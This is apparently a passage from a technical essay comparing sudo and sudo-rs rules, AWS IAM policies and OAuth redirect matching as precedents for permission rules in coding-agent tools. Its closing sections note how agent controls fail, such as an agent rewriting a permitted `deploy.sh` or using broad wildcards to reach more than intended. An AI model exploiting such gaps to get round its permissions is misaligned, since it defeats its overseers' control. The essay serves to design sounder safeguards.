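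An entry can also name a folder, such as `/usr/bin/`, to permit every program directly inside it. This includes programs installed later, just as a wildcard over an MCP server's tools includes tools added later.

### Order and exceptions

When several entries match, sudo applies the last one, as OpenCode does. The manual for a newer version of sudo, sudo-rs' *sudoers.5.md*, adds that the last match is "not necessarily the most specific match". The wording confused at least one administrator, who asked on sudo's mailing list what it meant for the order of his file. Miller (2007), who maintains sudo, replied in *Clarification of sudoers manual requested* that sudo reads the file in order.

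The manual's sample for `passwd`, the command that changes passwords, depends on this order:

```text
john ALL = /usr/bin/passwd ^[a-zA-Z0-9_]+$, !/usr/bin/passwd root
```

The first part is a regular expression that matches a single word made of letters, digits and underscores, so John can change the password of any user with such a name. The `!` in the second part forbids changing root's password. If the parts were in the opposite order, the general one would come last and John could change root's password too, which would give him full control of the machine.

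Many systems split the rules across several files in one folder. Sudo reads these files in alphabetical order, so how a file is numbered can change the effect of its rules. In the manual's example, a file named `1_whoops` loads after one named `10_second` because sudo compares the names as text, not numbers.

John's exception works because it removes one case from a narrow permission. The `!` is much weaker after `ALL`, which permits every command. The manual describes such exclusions as "advisory at best", because a user can run the same program under another name, and suggests backing them up with policy. A workplace policy may well restrain an employee who could be fired for breaking it, but it is less useful against an agent, which doesn't face that penalty.

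### Wildcards in arguments

In a sudo rule, a `*` in the program's path does not match a slash, so `/usr/bin/*` matches `/usr/bin/who` but not `/usr/bin/X11/xterm`. In the arguments, a `*` matches any text, including slashes and spaces. The manual therefore warns that a wildcard meant to complete one file name can also let in further files or options. One of its own sample entries, which lets a user change other people's passwords, also permits an extra option after the username on some systems, which the manual says "may not be desirable".

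Since version 1.9.10, administrators have been able to use regular expressions instead, as in John's entry. That expression can't match a space, so nothing can follow the user's name. The announcement's writer (Sudo, 2022) dislikes regular expressions, which are hard to debug and may be unreadable the next day, but recommends them because simple wildcards easily grant more than the administrator intended. For anything complicated, the manual suggests checking the arguments in a script rather than in the sudoers file.

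### A ban on wildcards and its partial reversal

sudo-rs is a rewrite of sudo in the programming language Rust. Ubuntu's *System utility replacements* lists it as the default from version 25.10 on, so many administrators have moved to it simply by upgrading. Its developers initially banned wildcards in arguments, which they considered a common configuration mistake. In the notes for version 0.2.8, sudo-rs gives the example of an entry meant only for deleting text files that, in the original sudo, could also permit deleting a whole folder.

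The ban meant that administrators had to either list every permitted combination of arguments for a program like `apt`, or name the program alone and allow it with any arguments. In the bug report *Merge from upstream*, pabouk (2026) argued that for programs with subcommands, such as `apt` and `systemctl` (which starts and stops services), the ban could make systems less secure by forcing administrators to allow many more commands than necessary.

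By then, the developers had prepared a compromise. In version 0.2.13, released on March 10, sudo-rs (2026) began to accept a standalone `*` as the last argument, meaning "zero or more following arguments". `visudo`, the editor for sudoers files, reports a wildcard anywhere else as an error. Ubuntu then marked the bug report as fixed.

In sudo-rs, `/usr/bin/apt upgrade *` now matches both `apt upgrade` and `apt upgrade --yes`, like the equivalent rules in Claude Code and Codex. The `*` can't be attached to part of a word. The entry permits any option after `upgrade`, so anyone who wants to exclude some has to list the permitted arguments exactly.

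Some existing rules still don't work. On the mailing list of Xymon, a server monitoring program, a user reported that Ubuntu 26.04 rejected a rule for checking disks because the rule had wildcards inside two device names. Another participant suggested moving the whole command into a small script and permitting the script. The script would still contain the wildcards, but the administrator would write it, so the person running it couldn't change what they cover.

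### AWS refuses whatever no policy allows

AWS policies deal with named actions instead of command lines. For example, `s3:GetObject` reads a file in S3, Amazon's storage service, and `s3:DeleteObject` deletes one. A policy statement allows or denies actions on particular resources:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:Get*",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*"
}
```

The action and the resource have separate patterns. This statement permits actions that begin with `Get`, but only on files in the storage area named `reports`.

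AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. A matching deny statement blocks a request even if other policies allow it, however many or how specific they are. If *A* is the set of requests that the policies allow and *D* the set they deny, AWS permits *A* \ *D*. The order of the statements doesn't matter, and AWS doesn't prompt anyone for approval.

| Statements | `s3:GetObject` | `s3:PutObject` | `s3:DeleteObject` |
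|---|---|---|---|
| none | refused | refused | refused |
| allow `s3:Get*` | permitted | refused | refused |
| allow `s3:*`, deny `s3:Delete*` | permitted | permitted | refused |
| deny `s3:*`, allow `s3:GetObject` | refused | refused | refused |

The third row does not fully protect stored files, because `s3:PutObject` can overwrite a file, which may destroy its contents as a deletion would. The last row shows the problem that Claude Code users have with `aws s3 ls`.

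AWS lets an author write the exception inside the deny statement by using `NotAction` in place of `Action`. The statement then denies everything except the actions it lists. It doesn't allow those actions, so a separate statement has to do that. Claude Code's `!` entries for files work on the same principle. An equivalent for commands would let an author deny all of `aws` except one subcommand, with deny rules still coming first.

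Administrators can also set a permissions boundary, a policy that limits what a user's own policies can grant but grants nothing itself. With a boundary *B*, those policies permit at most (*A* ∩ *B*) \ *D*. If somebody later gives the user an overly broad wildcard, it still can't permit anything outside *B*.

### Actions that AWS adds later

Each AWS action has a fixed name that usually starts with a verb, so `s3:Get*` is easier to interpret than a pattern over shell commands. But in AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, `secretsmanager:Get*` matches `GetSecretValue`, the action that returns the secret. `s3:Get*` doesn't match `s3:ListBucket`, so a user with only `s3:Get*` can read a file whose name they know but can't list the files.

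AWS regularly adds features, and a wildcard covers any new action whose name matches. For example, `s3:Get*` covers `GetObjectAttributes`, which AWS introduced long after many customers had written their policies. This is the same problem as `get_secrets` on an MCP server, except that Amazon chooses the names. Covering new actions is useful in a deny statement, because `s3:Delete*` will also block deletion actions that AWS adds later.

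AWS advises customers to grant only the permissions a task requires, but accepts that many will start with broad policies and narrow them later. To help, it shows when a user or program last used its permissions. Its IAM Access Analyzer tool can also draft a policy from a log of past activity and identify unused permissions. The draft reflects only the period the log covers, so it can omit an action that a program needs once a year.

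An agent product could do something similar with its own log. If a user has approved twelve different `git log` commands and no other `git` commands, the product could suggest a rule for `git log`. That suggestion would be based on more evidence than a prompt usually shows, which is a single command.

### OAuth's return address

When someone signs in to an app through OAuth, the app sends their browser to a login server. After the login, the server sends the browser back to the app's address with a short code that the app exchanges for access to the account. Whoever receives the code may be able to use it, so the server must send it only to the right address. The app's developer registers that address in advance, in effect as an allow rule, and the server compares each request with it.

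Some servers let developers register a pattern instead of a complete address. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that one pattern could cover several addresses, such as those of an app with many subdomains. Developers could also add information to the end of the address, for example to record what the user was doing before signing in.

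The document, RFC 9700, reports several successful attacks on such patterns. Some servers interpreted wildcards too broadly and accepted addresses on a different domain. Others interpreted them correctly, but the pattern covered every subdomain, including one that an outsider had taken over. Even a narrow pattern could be unsafe if the app had a page that forwarded visitors to other sites.

A better matcher would have fixed only the first of these problems. Lodderstedt and colleagues concluded that patterns were too hard to implement and manage correctly, and now require servers to check that the two addresses are identical, character by character. (If a server can verify that a request really comes from the app and that nobody has altered it, it may trust the address without this check.)

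Exact comparison also rejects harmless variations. If a developer registers `https://app.example/callback`, the server refuses the same address with a trailing slash. The developer will normally discover this when they first test the login, and can then correct the address or register a second one.

Developers can still use OAuth's separate `state` field to record what the user was doing, and the server returns it unchanged. The address can stay fixed because it doesn't have to include this varying information.

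### The exception for local ports

Only the port number in an address may vary, and only for an app on the user's own computer. The port number identifies which program should receive a connection. The app often has to use whichever port is free, so its developer can't register the number in advance.

The test cases in a code change on GitHub show how this works in Fosite, a software library for building login servers. The last row below isn't from those tests but follows from RFC 9700:

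| Registered address | Address in the request | Match |
|---|---|---|
| `http://localhost/callback` | `http://localhost/callback` | yes |
| `http://localhost/callback` | `http://localhost:9999/callback` | yes |
| `http://127.0.0.1/callback` | `http://localhost:9999/callback` | no |
| `https://app.example/callback` | `https://app.example:8443/callback` | no |

`localhost` and `127.0.0.1` normally both refer to the user's own computer, but the server treats them as different. The change was meant to help MCP clients, many of which register a `localhost` address. According to the change's author, an earlier standard defined the exception only for numeric addresses, so even this small exception left room for disagreement.

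The exception for port numbers is much safer than a `*` in the middle of the address. The server first separates the port from the rest of the address and then ignores only the port, so no text in that position can change the host or the page.

### What agents can borrow

An app has one or a few return addresses, and its developer knows them before anyone signs in. A user can likewise list in advance the MCP tools an agent needs or the hosts it has to contact, so exact rules for these will rarely cause extra prompts. Shell commands are harder to list in advance because the agent writes new ones all the time, as users of GitLab's exact approvals found.

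For commands, sudo-rs is the more useful precedent. Its developers wanted to remove argument wildcards, for good reasons, but administrators still needed a final wildcard for routine maintenance so that they could permit one subcommand without permitting the whole program. People who supervise coding agents will probably need one too.

A script like the one recommended to the Xymon user would also suit agents, as long as it is stored where they can't change it. The sudo manual warns that a user who can edit a permitted program may be able to replace it with another. Coding agents routinely edit files, so an exact rule for `./deploy.sh` offers little protection if the agent can rewrite `deploy.sh` without asking.

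Another option is to give the agent a dedicated tool instead of a shell command. For example, a tool named `restart_service` could take the service name as its only argument. A rule could then match the tool's name exactly and restrict that argument, much as OAuth fixes everything except the port. Inspect's argument patterns already support such rules. Somebody has to build the tool, though, so this makes sense mainly for actions that are frequent and risky.

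AWS's default is harder to apply to coding agents. A typical cloud application makes the same kinds of request every day, so its developers can find the missing permissions during testing and add them. A coding agent may need a command it has never used before, and refusing every such command would stop much of its work. Asking a person is a reasonable substitute while someone is watching. AWS's approach works well for an agent that runs unattended on a fixed task, such as a nightly test run. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode and Gemini CLI's unattended runs already work in much the same way.
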